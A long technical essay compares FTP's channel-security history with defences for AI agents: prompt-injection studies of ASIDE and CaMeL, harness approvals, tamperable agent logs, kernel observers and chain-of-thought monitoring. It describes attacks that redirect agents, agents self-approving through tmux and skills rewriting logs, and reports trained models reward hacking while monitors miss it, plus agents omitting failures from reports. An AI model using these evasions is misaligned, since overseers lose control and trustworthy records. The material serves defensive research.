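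A model may have the correct label and still not act on it. In one of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could perfectly distinguish instructions from data in the vectors that ASIDE produced, yet the harder attacks worked 41.3% of the time with ASIDE and 43.3% without it. Changing how the data enters the model made correct behavior possible, but the fine-tuning, which included no examples of attacks, did not make it reliable.

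ASIDE also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add it. The experiments used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and single exchanges in which the division between instructions and data was clear. They did not cover long agent sessions or cases like the README file, where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data.

### Keeping the plan in ordinary code

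CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed to limit the effects of a model confusing instructions with data. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the tools' outputs. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. To interpret a document, the program calls a second model that has no tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter stores that model's answers as tagged variables and checks the tags against security policies before each tool call.

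Suppose a user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants' details. The program queries the database, has the second model summarize the result, and sends the summary to Julie. A hostile entry in the database can distort the summary or other values and influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step that emails the applicants' details to someone else. If the program had taken Julie's address from a document, that document could supply a different one. The tags and policies are meant to prevent this.

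Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL with such policies switched off, in systems where one agent gives work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it.

The remaining successes all occurred at the handoff between agents. In a demonstration with the applicants' database, the first agent's program sent a second agent a message containing the summary and a request to notify Julie. The second agent's planning model treated the whole message, including the hostile instruction inside the summary, as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of them uses an untrusted tool and they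 can pass results to one another freely.

Their remedy splits each handoff into a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which it does not. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. With this rule in force, none of the attacks succeeded. FTP also separated instructions from content, but it had nothing like the interpreter's check. Its servers accepted commands on the control connection even when the commands came from a file that an attacker had uploaded elsewhere.

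The average overstates what CaMeL adds for recent models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and that in a large outside test, attackers who adapted succeeded against every frontier model.

On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The divided handoff reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Completion fell partly because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defense, measured about 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds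 with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as with no defense.

### What the model believes and what the harness enforces

Suppose a tool's output contains the sentence "The administrator approved this deletion at 14:10". If the model decides whether the approval exists, safety depends on whether it recognizes the sentence as tool output. Alternatively, the harness can hold the deletion, show the command to the administrator and wait for a key press. The command then does not run without that key press, even if the model believes the sentence.

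Claude Code uses both methods. When a background task finishes, the agent receives a notice in its conversation, although nobody has typed anything. In July 2026, Anthropic added a statement to these notices that no human input has occurred, to keep the agent from acting on made-up approvals in the conversation. The statement is an observed value, because the harness can detect whether anyone has typed. But it reaches the model as text, and the model has to give it more weight than a false approval nearby.

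A restriction that a user types into the conversation also depends on a model. If the user writes "don't push", auto mode's classifier finds the sentence in the transcript and blocks pushes. Claude Code sometimes condenses the earlier part of a long session to fit what a model can read at once. Anthropic warns that this can remove the restriction, and advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule, which the harness stores outside the conversation and applies in every mode. However, deny rules match a command as written, so they can miss the same command if the agent writes it in another form.

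Enforcement by the harness works only if the harness can identify who sent an approval. Claude Code once treated messages from scheduled tasks and from other services' automatic triggers as keyboard input, so in auto mode they could approve a pending action. It now classes them as notifications, which cannot approve actions. In cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, an add-on program called a hook could replace the user's answer to a question before the agent read it, until Anthropic removed that ability.

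An agent may be able to answer even a real keyboard prompt itself. Many developers run Claude Code inside tmux, a program that manages terminal windows and lets other programs type into them. An agent with a shell could use tmux to press the approval key. Auto mode's classifier has a rule against this, but enforcing it depends on a model's judgement. Running the agent's shell where it cannot contact tmux would remove the need for that judgement.

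### Who can write the settings

The settings that determine when the harness asks for approval are also files, and several parties may be able to write them. Claude Code reads some from the user's home directory and others from the project's folder. Anyone who contributes to a repository can put a settings file in it, and a developer who downloads the code gets the file too. Since version 2.1.142, Claude Code has not let a project's settings files switch on auto mode, according to Hightower's *Claude Code* (2026). They also cannot switch on the mode that skips almost all checks. The harness enforces both restrictions in ordinary code, so they apply regardless of what the model has read.

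Claude Code's protection against project files that request auto mode weakened when auto mode became the default. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores such a request and uses its built-in default, even if the user's own settings file names a different mode. In terminal sessions, that default is now normally auto mode. Read literally, the documentation implies that a repository requesting auto mode would get it, even if the user's own file specifies manual approval. A user can prevent this by naming the mode on the command line, which overrides every settings file, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organization. A project file can also still select a mode that lets the agent edit and delete files inside the project without asking.

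The agent could also write these files itself. Auto mode normally lets it edit anything in the project without review, except Claude Code's own settings and files that other programs run automatically, such as shell startup scripts. The classifier has to approve changes to these, even if the user has written a rule that allows them. Users who do not want a model to make that decision can start a restricted session, in which the classifier cannot approve such changes.

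## Whether the record is intact and matches what happened

The log of what an agent did is usually a file, often on the same computer as the agent. Giving the log its own channel does not stop someone from rewriting it later, or guarantee that an entry describes the event it appears to describe. An approval may refer to a command that changed before it ran, and a success message may refer to someone else's file transfer.

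### Logs that a stranger can edit

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar agents. Most agents of this kind keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or skill can overwrite. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with programs, that teaches the agent a new task.

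The researchers tried to alter each agent's log by sending the agent chat messages, without any other access to the computer. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. Attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, against IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, and against NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox. They failed only against Nanobot, the smallest of the four. OpenClaw also has a security audit that looks for `eval`, a command that runs text as code, but the audit misses the command if a line break separates it from its parentheses, much as a packet boundary caused FireWall-1 to misread FTP traffic.

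On Linux, an administrator can mark a log file as append-only, so that programs can add lines at the end but cannot change or delete earlier ones. However, an agent whose shell has administrator rights can remove the mark, and any program that is allowed to add lines can add false ones. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend that only the harness have write access, and that the harness write to append-only storage or use a format that reveals changes.

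*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) assumes that attackers cannot delete or modify recorded events or falsify their origin. Its log is append-only and sits in an isolated environment that the agents cannot access. This protects events after they arrive, but the assumption about their origin needs separate support, because the events come from the agents' side of the boundary and the log preserves whatever it receives. The same kind of monitor, applied to the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw or NemoClaw, would read text that a stranger could edit through chat.

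### A chain of three entries

A hash chain can reveal changes even when an intruder has write access to the file. With each entry, the logging program stores a hash calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, the sign ‖ joins two pieces of text, and H is a hash function for which nobody can in practice find two texts with the same hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters:

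| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 list `/backups` | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03 delete `/backups/july` | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 14:04 list `/backups` | b940 | 2fd3 |

A reviewer checks the log by recalculating every hash. If an intruder changes entry 2 to `delete /tmp/cache`, its text no longer produces b940, so the check fails. If the intruder also replaces b940 with the correct hash for the new text, the check fails at entry 3, whose hash depended on b940. But the intruder can recalculate that hash too, because the method is public and needs no secret. The result is a valid chain that ends in a different hash. Removing entry 3 is even easier because the first two entries already form a valid chain.

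To detect these changes, someone has to keep the latest hash, 2fd3, where the intruder cannot alter it, for instance on another machine.

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain, with 2fd3 kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder rewrites entry 2 and leaves the hashes | Revealed | Revealed |
| Intruder removes entry 2 | Revealed | Revealed |
| Intruder rewrites entry 2 and recalculates the hashes | Not revealed | Revealed |
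| Intruder removes entry 3 | Not revealed | Revealed |
| Entry 2 was false when the program wrote it | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| The program never logged the deletion | Not revealed | Not revealed |

The logging program could also calculate the hashes with a secret key. An intruder without the key could not rewrite entry 2 convincingly but could still cut off the end of the log. Sending out the latest hash makes both kinds of tampering detectable, but only for entries logged before the hash was sent. If the program sends it once a minute, an intruder can rewrite up to a minute of entries without detection. The hashes cannot restore a lost entry, so investigators also need a copy of the log.

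### Logging from a protected layer

The last two rows of the table concern what enters the log. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Omega, a system that routes every outside action through the software that records it. Omega also treats the cloud company that owns the computers as a possible attacker, so it runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, where the processor prevents the company from reading or changing the memory.

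The design divides that machine into three privilege levels. Agents and the language model run at the lowest level, and the software that manages and records them runs above it. An agent cannot directly access the network or the disk. To call a tool or message another agent, it has to send a request to the managing software, which checks it against the user's policy and logs both the request and the decision.

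Omega stores its data on a disk that the cloud company controls. Its encryption exposes any change to an entry, but the company could still replace the whole log with an older, valid copy that lacks the most recent entries. This is the same weakness as in the removal of entry 3. Omega numbers the entries with a trusted counter that can only increase, so the last number in an old copy is lower than the counter's current value.

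At the end of a task, the user receives the result, the relevant part of the log, and a hardware-backed attestation report that they can verify. The report covers hashes of the user's input, the policy, the result, the agent's code and the model. It also includes a nonce, a number the user chose for that request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts the report, a genuine copy of Omega computed that result for that request. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works.

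The working prototype lacks the privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the managing software. Bodea and colleagues measured its speed without these levels and estimated that adding them would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%. The paper therefore shows that the design is fast, but it does not demonstrate the barrier between the agent and the log. Omega also cannot directly observe what happens at an outside service. It can check the tool's identity and record the request and the answer, but it must rely on the tool's report that a file was saved.

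### How an attacker steals an FTP transfer

An intact record can also refer to the wrong event. FTP has had this problem since its designers separated the control and data connections. Each data connection has to belong to a particular command on the control connection, but the original protocol has no reliable way to verify this.

Suppose a client sends PASV and the server replies that it is listening on port 51210. An attacker connects to that port before the client does. The client's connection also appears to succeed, because the server's operating system accepts it in the background. The client then sends `RETR payroll.txt`. The server sends the file over the attacker's connection, closes that connection, and reports on the control connection that the transfer is complete. As Bernstein explains, the attacker now has the file, and the client has an empty one despite the success message.

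If the client is uploading, the attacker can replace the file with one of their own. If the client's file is small, the client may not detect this, because the file fits into its TCP buffers (memory for data waiting to go out) and appears to have been sent. The attacker can also steal the connection when the client uses PORT, by connecting to the client's port before the server does. During an upload, the attacker then receives the file, and the server stores an empty one and again reports success.

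The attacker does not need to read or write anything on the client's control connection. Allman and Ostermann explain that many operating systems handed out port numbers in increasing order, so an attacker could make an ordinary transfer, note the port and guess the next one. All the messages the client received were genuine, and the server had sent the file. The error was in treating the success message as referring to the client's own data connection.

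A message on Bugtraq described the theft in December 1997, although *File Transfer Protocol allows data connection hijacking via PASV mode race condition* (CERT/CC, 2002) dates its discovery to February 1999. The computer manufacturer SGI listed it as the "Pizza Thief" exploit and considered it minor, but Gregory Lundberg, a developer of the FTP server wu-ftpd, called it unacceptable that FTP could not even detect the theft. In *FTP Data Connection Assurance* (2002), he also mentioned several attack programs and one claimed case at a vendor's site.

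### Tying the two connections together

The simplest defence is for the server to drop any data connection that doesn't come from the same address as the control connection. Bernstein recommends this for every server, but it fails if the attacker and the client share an address because they use the same multiuser computer or proxy. An attacker on the right network may also be able to forge the address. For PORT transfers, the client can check that the connection comes from the server's address, but an attacker can log in to the same server and have it connect to the client's port, which is a form of the bounce attack. The client then sees a connection from the correct address, even though it belongs to the attacker's session.

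Random port numbers make the data connection harder to find. If a server chooses among all 64,512 ports from 1024 up, an attacker who tries 1,000 of them has about a 1.6% chance of finding the right one. Lundberg warned that the number of ports was small enough for attackers with many machines to search. CERT/CC notes that random ports also give no protection against someone who can read the control connection, because the server has to send the port number over it.

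Bernstein describes a way to stop the PASV attack without encryption. The operating system would refuse every connection attempt after the first, so if an attacker connected first, the client's attempt would fail and it would never request the file. Most operating systems could not do this. Lundberg proposed a check before each transfer. The client would use a new command to send the server the address and port from which it had opened the data connection. The server would reply with the address and port it observed on the connection it had accepted, and the client would cancel the transfer if they differed from its own. This check would distinguish two users of the same computer, because their connections come from different ports. It would presumably have failed behind an address translator, which makes the two ends observe different addresses or ports for the same connection.

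The strongest of these defences uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites. When a client and server start a TLS session on the control connection, they agree on a secret that they can reuse to open later connections faster. If the server accepts only data connections that resume this session, an attacker who guesses the port still cannot connect without the secret. Encrypting both connections is not enough by itself, because the client usually sends its password only on the control connection, so an attacker can set up an encrypted data connection without one.

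Reviewers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, wanted to make session reuse compulsory. Their comments are in the draft's history. In 2003, Eric Rescorla objected that the draft presented session reuse as a way to save computation when it was "a critical security feature". A year later, Steven Bellovin, whose advice had made PASV popular, wrote that the suggestion "needs to be mandatory", and Russ Housley also considered a strong link between the two channels a requirement. The final standard, *Securing FTP with TLS* (RFC 4217; Ford-Hutchinson, 2005), does not require session reuse. It calls it "reasonable" for a server to insist on a resumed session, and still gives saved computation as the benefit. It adds that a malicious client can hijack data connections if clients do not identify themselves with certificates.

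The server vsftpd began to require resumed sessions by default in version 2.1.0. A year earlier, its developer, Chris Evans, had published an account of how encrypted connections could be stolen, and had thought of session reuse as "a cheezy form of authentication". In the announcement, *vsftpd 210 released* (2009), Evans wrote that many clients already reused sessions, whether or not by design. In the comments, several users reported that their clients had stopped working with the error "session reuse required", and one software supplier complained that some other servers disconnected any client that tried to reuse a session. Evans pointed them to a setting that turns the requirement off, which one user said had helped greatly.

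*ftps server tls reuse*, a 2024 announcement from the maker of another file server, SFTPPlus, describes a fix for the same flaw, which it calls critical. Earlier versions did not enforce session reuse, so a stranger could hijack a data connection by guessing. To avoid breaking existing installations, the update leaves the check off until an administrator turns it on.

Session reuse shows that the same client opened both connections, but it does not identify the file. The session secret is still correct if the client confuses two transfers or a connection breaks halfway. To confirm that the right bytes arrived, the client needs a hash of the file from a source it trusts.

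### Approvals, scripts and final reports

A person who approves an agent's command faces the same difficulty as the FTP client, because the approval and the execution are separate events. Suppose Dana approves the deletion of `/backups/july`. If the harness records only that she approved it and then asks the agent for the command again, the agent can supply a different one. The harness should save the exact command Dana read and run that copy.

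Even an unchanged command can have a different effect a minute later. If it deletes `/backups/oldest`, and that name is a link to another directory, someone can point the link at August's backups after Dana approves the command. The command's hash would still match. The harness has to find out which directory the name refers to, show Dana that directory, and make sure the deletion applies to it.

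Scripts allow a larger substitution because the command a reviewer approves contains only the script's name. After the reviewer reads `cleanup.sh` and approves the command, the agent or a program it started can edit the script before it runs. Pirch and colleagues describe related tricks in which a skill overwrites a helper script, registers its own version of a trusted tool, or changes the list of directories where the shell looks for programs. When the agent calls the tool it intended to use, a different one runs. NemoClaw makes some directories read-only, but a skill can still redirect a trusted tool.

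Pirch and colleagues also tested a skill that downloads more code and immediately runs it. This worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and the test did not apply to IronClaw. Reviewing every line of the skill would not have revealed the harmful code, because the skill downloaded it later. A harness can guard against a changed script by copying it to a place the agent cannot write to, checking the copy's hash against the one from the review, and running that copy. If it checks and runs the original file instead, an attacker can replace the file in between. The harness has to check any other files the script loads in the same way, and unless it blocks the script's network access, the script can download and run unchecked code.

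The agent's final report can also fail to match the run, even if nobody has changed anything. For example, it can truthfully describe the finished part of a task but leave out the obstacle that stopped the rest.

Suppose an agent has to add up the invoices for January, February and March, but the March file is missing. It reports that it has added up the invoices and gives a total. As with the server's success message, the reader assumes more than the report states, in this case that the total covers all three months. A hash chain would preserve the report but not reveal the omission, and an instruction to report obstacles would still rely on the model to mention it. The harness has an independent record of the problem because the attempt to open the March file returned an error.

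Checking the results the task requires is more useful than attaching every error to the final report. Agents often try a wrong path, get an error and then find the right one, so readers would soon ignore a list of every error. In the example, the harness could confirm that the agent opened a file for each of the three months, and mark March as missing if the agent did not open a file for that month.

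Pirch and colleagues had to solve this problem in their experiments, since an agent's answer is poor evidence of whether an attack worked and a later action can undo the attack's effect. They used small programs in the core of the operating system to detect events, such as a write to a protected file, as they happened. This method can still miss events, because a monitor attached to one process does not automatically cover any others that process starts, and Docker, a common tool for isolating software, starts programs under a different parent process. The researchers had to add rules for both cases.

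### What a bound record contains

For a record to be bound to an event, it needs enough observed detail that it could not equally well describe another event. The deletion in the three-entry log might have this record:

| Part of the record | Example | Mismatch it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the run | Run 8841, step 2 | An approval or result from another run |
| Exact action | Hash of the full command and of the directory it resolved to | A command or target that changed after approval |
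| Code | Hash of every script the command runs | A script that changed after review |
| Approval | Dana's approval of that action's hash, valid once | An approval of something else, or one used twice |
| Observed result | Exit code 0, and a list of the files that disappeared | A final report that leaves out a failure |
| Previous entry | 7c1e | A missing or reordered entry |

The approval and the result have to be observed values, because a hash of the agent's own description would bind the record only to that description.

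An approval needs a limit on its use because an agent can repeat an approved action exactly. In an example from Bodea and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, but the agent also reads a hostile instruction that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The second purchase is identical to the first except that it comes later in the run. A policy in Omega can stop it by counting the agent's calls to the purchasing tool.

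The timing of the record also matters. If the harness writes it only after the action is over, a crash in the middle of the deletion leaves no entry in the log. If the harness writes a single entry beforehand that records the deletion as successful, the log may describe a deletion that never finished. The harness can avoid both errors by recording the run, the action and the approval before it starts the command, then adding the observed result in a second entry that contains the first one's hash. If the second entry is missing, the outcome is unknown, and someone has to check the directory to see what is left.

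## Encryption that protects a channel and blinds the observer

Firewalls and address translators could help FTP only because they could read its control connection, which anyone else on the path could also read. TLS encryption hides the commands from everyone on the path and lets each end detect any change to them. If a translator changes an encrypted PORT command to make a transfer work, it breaks the connection, just as an attacker would by changing the command to steal a file.

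### What each device loses

Ford-Hutchinson wrote the standard for FTP over TLS, which appeared in October 2005, and in the same month wrote a draft for people who design and run firewalls. The draft, *FTP/TLS Friendly Firewalls* (Ford-Hutchinson, 2005), describes how encryption affects four kinds of device.

Packet filters based on address and port still work, because encryption doesn't change the connections or ports. A firewall that inspects commands can no longer read the PORT command or the 227 reply, so it can't identify which port to open. The administrator has to write a fixed rule for data connections and turn off any rule about the form of commands. For example, Check Point's requirement that every packet end with a newline would block most encrypted packets. Ford-Hutchinson complains that one major vendor, which the draft does not name, calls turning off such rules a security issue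 and makes it very hard to do.

When the control connection is encrypted, a translator can no longer rewrite the private addresses in PORT commands and 227 replies. A client with a private address can still use PASV with a server that has a public address, because the client opens both connections. A client with a public address can use PORT with a server behind a translator if the client can reach the server's control port. If both are behind translators, neither command works without further arrangements.

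The fourth device is a proxy, which acts as the server to the client and as the client to the server. TLS is designed to stop outsiders from doing this, so the session generally fails. The proxy may work if the administrator makes it an endpoint of the encrypted session.

Ford-Hutchinson also warns that a firewall may close the control connection during a long transfer because the connection is silent. The file then arrives without the 226 reply that confirms the transfer. The draft tells administrators to set the time limit longer than the largest file takes to transfer.

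### Returning to plain text after login

The standard, RFC 4217, offers a compromise for networks with such devices. The client starts encryption with `AUTH TLS`, logs in, and sends `PROT P` to encrypt the data connections. It then sends `CCC` ("clear command channel"). The server replies with code 200 and stops encrypting the control connection but keeps it open. Later commands travel as plain text, so the firewall can read `PORT` again. The files stay encrypted, and the server accepts no more `PROT` commands, so someone who tampers with the exposed commands cannot use `PROT` to turn that encryption off.

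Ford-Hutchinson says the `CCC` command is needed because of the limitations of firewalls and address translators, but warns of "serious security issues" and allows servers to refuse it. IBM added `CCC` to one of its operating systems and similarly explained that encrypting the control connection prevents the firewall from translating addresses, while leaving it unencrypted may let an intruder read sensitive information.

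`CCC` keeps the password secret but exposes file names and addresses. It also lets gateways act on the text of the control connection again, which brings back the risk of attacks like the one on FireWall-1.

### Opening a port without reading the commands

Administrators can keep the control connection encrypted if they give the firewall another rule for allowing data connections. The simplest is to allow a fixed range of ports, as Bellovin and Ford-Hutchinson recommend, but this leaves the whole range open even when no transfer is under way.

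A proxy that is one end of the encrypted session can read every command and apply detailed rules. The user then has to trust the proxy with the password and, if it also handles the data connections, with the files.

The client can also ask the firewall directly to open a port. In 2005, Ford-Hutchinson could only point to a working group that was designing such requests. *Port Control Protocol (PCP)* (Wing, Cheshire and colleagues, 2013) later specified them for firewalls and translators. Suppose the client at 10.0.0.5 listens on port 50000. It requests a mapping to that port, and the translator replies that outsiders can reach it at port 61000 of 203.0.113.7. The client can then write `PORT 203,0,113,7,238,72` itself and send it over the encrypted connection, so the translator doesn't have to find or rewrite the command. The mapping expires unless the client renews it.

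PCP avoids the mistake that made the bounce attack possible. The device normally opens a port only to the address the request came from, which it reads from the packet's header. The request's content also includes the client's address, but only as a check. If the two addresses differ, another translator has altered the packet on the way. An optional feature called `THIRD_PARTY` lets one computer request mappings for another. Wing and colleagues require devices without stronger authentication to leave it out, because an attacker could use it to expose another computer or steal its traffic.

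As in the applet attack, the source address does not identify the program that sent a request. PCP's basic security model allows this because the device may grant only openings that the same computer could already have created through ordinary traffic.

### The internet architects' advice

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's overall design, generalized from cases like this in *Transport Protocol Path Signals* (Hardie, 2019). The paper distinguishes implicit from explicit signals. A device on the path infers an implicit signal from messages that the two ends sent each other for their own purposes. A firewall that reads PORT relies on an implicit signal, while one that receives a PCP request relies on an explicit one.

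The board urges designers to encrypt by default and accept that devices on the path will lose their implicit signals. Designers should replace an implicit signal with an explicit one only if the sender intends those devices to use it. The explicit signal should be separate from the messages that control the connection, so that devices cannot infer more than the sender meant to reveal. It should also be protected so that the two ends can detect changes.

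*Considerations on Application - Network Collaboration Using Path Signals* (Arkko, Hardie and colleagues, 2023) describes how devices came to rely on whatever information was easy to read instead of the information they needed, even though what they read could be incomplete or wrong. Protocols also became hard to change, because an improvement might break devices that depended on the old behavior, and this discouraged people from deploying more secure versions. FTP's `CCC` command fits that description, since it removes encryption to suit the firewall.

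Explicit signals that are separate from the connection protect privacy, but they are easier to fake, a weakness Hardie acknowledges. A program that falsely announces the end of a TCP connection disrupts its own communication, because the other end acts on the announcement too. If it sends a false message meant only for the firewall, the other end is unaffected, and the firewall cannot check the message against the encrypted traffic.

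Arkko and colleagues add that "authentication does not equal trust" and that a device should limit its response to a signal according to how much it trusts the sender. They admit that the list of well-designed examples "is not long". One is the spin bit in QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP that encrypts nearly all its control information. The spin bit lets devices measure delays but reveals little else.

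### Where an observer can read an agent's text

A harness that uses a remote model normally exchanges text with it over TLS, so an observer on the network is in the same position as a firewall handling encrypted FTP. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that such an observer can detect a connection to a model provider but cannot tell which program opened it, and that the provider may share its network addresses with unrelated services. A model that runs on the user's own computer produces no such traffic.

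Patterns of activity do not make up for the text that encryption hides. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins" of agents, the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based on processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent. A detector on the computer itself, which also used evidence such as recent lookups of server names, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. But those lookups stayed available for only one to five minutes, and a scan caught an intermittently connected agent only about a third of the time. The detector also finds agents without reading what they do. The researchers tested 12 synthetic agents on a single workstation.

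The text is readable at both ends of the connection, in the harness and on the inference server that runs the model. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a third place, a proxy on the agent's computer that decrypts outgoing traffic. The paper combines the decrypted text with a capture of the raw packets. Like the FTP proxy, this one can read the session because it has become an endpoint of the connection.

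Each position gives the observer different information:

| Position of the observer | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Destination, timing and amount of traffic | The text, and actions that stay on the computer |
| Gateway for tool requests | Requests sent through it, with their arguments | Actions that take another route |
| Harness | Model's input and output, tool calls and results | Much of what a program does once it is running |
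| Inference server | Model's input and output | Whether a tool call ran, and its effects except as the harness reports them |
| Operating system's kernel | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The request and the stated reason behind them |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act, including tool calls, programs it starts, direct network connections and tasks it leaves for a scheduler, and analyzes how many of them a control can check from different positions. By its analysis, a basic gateway reliably checks one route, the harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13. The kernel also has the least context, so it may record that a process opened `/data/r.txt` but not which tool or conversation was responsible.

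The researchers then replayed 15 fixed actions, covering four of the routes, and compared each control's records with a separate kernel sensor. A gateway and the harness's permission system together checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked none of the tool calls but all of the other actions except one network message. Toyoda and colleagues did not run all three controls together, but the combination would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Here, a check means only that a control evaluated the action, not that it made the right decision.

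An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that the agent used a route the observer does not cover. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating uncovered routes as unknown. An empty log is informative only where the deployment forces all traffic of a certain kind through the observer.

### Linking the text to its effects

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both the model's text and the agent's effects on the computer, without changes to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt TLS traffic, and copies the model's input just before encryption and the model's output just after decryption. Another records events such as program launches, file openings and network connections.

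AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways. It follows the processes that descend from the agent, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matches file names or web addresses and other names in the response with those in the events. A second language model reads the combined record and assesses the risk. In one test, a project's README led an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model recognized the attack.

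This method keeps observed and reported values distinct, because the file access comes from the kernel and the explanation comes from the agent. But the second model reads both, so text in the record might influence its verdict. Auto mode avoids this risk by removing prose.

AgentSight's links also break when an action happens much later. An agent might write a script and add it to `cron`, the Linux scheduler, to run in an hour. `cron` is not a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far outside the time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The kernel program passes the label to any process the agent starts and to any file those processes write. When `cron` later opens the script, it picks up the label, and so does the network connection the script makes. An investigator can follow the label back to the request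 that produced the script.

Both systems slow the agent down a little:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The first column averages three runs and the others average five, and agents vary from run to run. With its labels switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster, which suggests that the smallest differences are noise. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% for a kernel observer that tracks only processes and files.

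AgentLoupe's overhead is low enough for ordinary use, but Bao and colleagues demonstrated it on two attacks and have not measured how often it misses a link or adds a false one. A label that spreads to every file a process touches could eventually connect almost everything. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks follows from AgentSight's design, and they list a direct comparison as future work.

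Encryption also sharpens a trade-off in where to place the observer. A device elsewhere on the network is hard for an agent to alter but can read very little. An observer on the agent's computer can read almost everything, but an agent with administrator rights there can alter it.

### Written reasoning as a source for monitors

An observer that can read the model's output may also see the reasoning the model writes before it acts. In Hardie's terms, this reasoning is an implicit signal, because the model writes it to work out an answer and a monitor reads it for another purpose. A false step in the reasoning is likely to harm the answer, much as a false message about a TCP connection disrupts the connection, but only while the answer depends on the reasoning.

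Studies from 2025, including one by Baker and colleagues, found that training a model against a monitor can make its reasoning less informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether a flawed reward has the same effect when training involves no monitor. They trained two versions of each of three open-weight models on three tasks. One version earned rewards for doing what the prompt asked, and the other for exceeding a word limit, preferring Gemini's answers to equally good ones from Claude, or writing code that passed some tests and failed others.

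Earlier tests often put a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer, so a monitor could succeed just by finding that hint in the reasoning. Here both versions received the same prompts, which did not reveal the flawed reward. The monitor read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different aim.

The versions with flawed rewards misbehaved in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the misbehavior. Yan and Hewitt scored it by multiplying the share of runs flagged in the first group by the share left unflagged in the second, so a perfect monitor would score 1. The average score was 0.17. Flagging runs by coin toss would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the monitor did worse than chance, mainly because it flagged so little. On the task of comparing answers from Gemini and Claude,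 no model's score exceeded 0.04.

In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times too long. They discussed the prompt in their reasoning, but training had shaped their answers directly. A program that counted words would have caught every violation. However, developers want to read reasoning mainly to find flaws they have not anticipated, and they have no such program for those.

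Developers can use Yan and Hewitt's remedy without knowing the flaw in the reward in advance. A language model examines answers from the training run along with their rewards and guesses what the reward favors. The developers add this description to the prompts during training, and the model being trained learns to mention the real aim in its reasoning. One model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The remedy makes the misbehavior easier to detect but leaves the flawed reward in place.

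In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) studied three other causes of damage: training that shortens the reasoning, training against a monitor, and training on synthetic documents that changes how the model reasons elsewhere. They then trained the damaged models to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, as they had done earlier with the mathematics trick. This restored most or all of what the monitors had lost. The same training also helped monitors predict unsafe behavior in models whose reasoning was undamaged.

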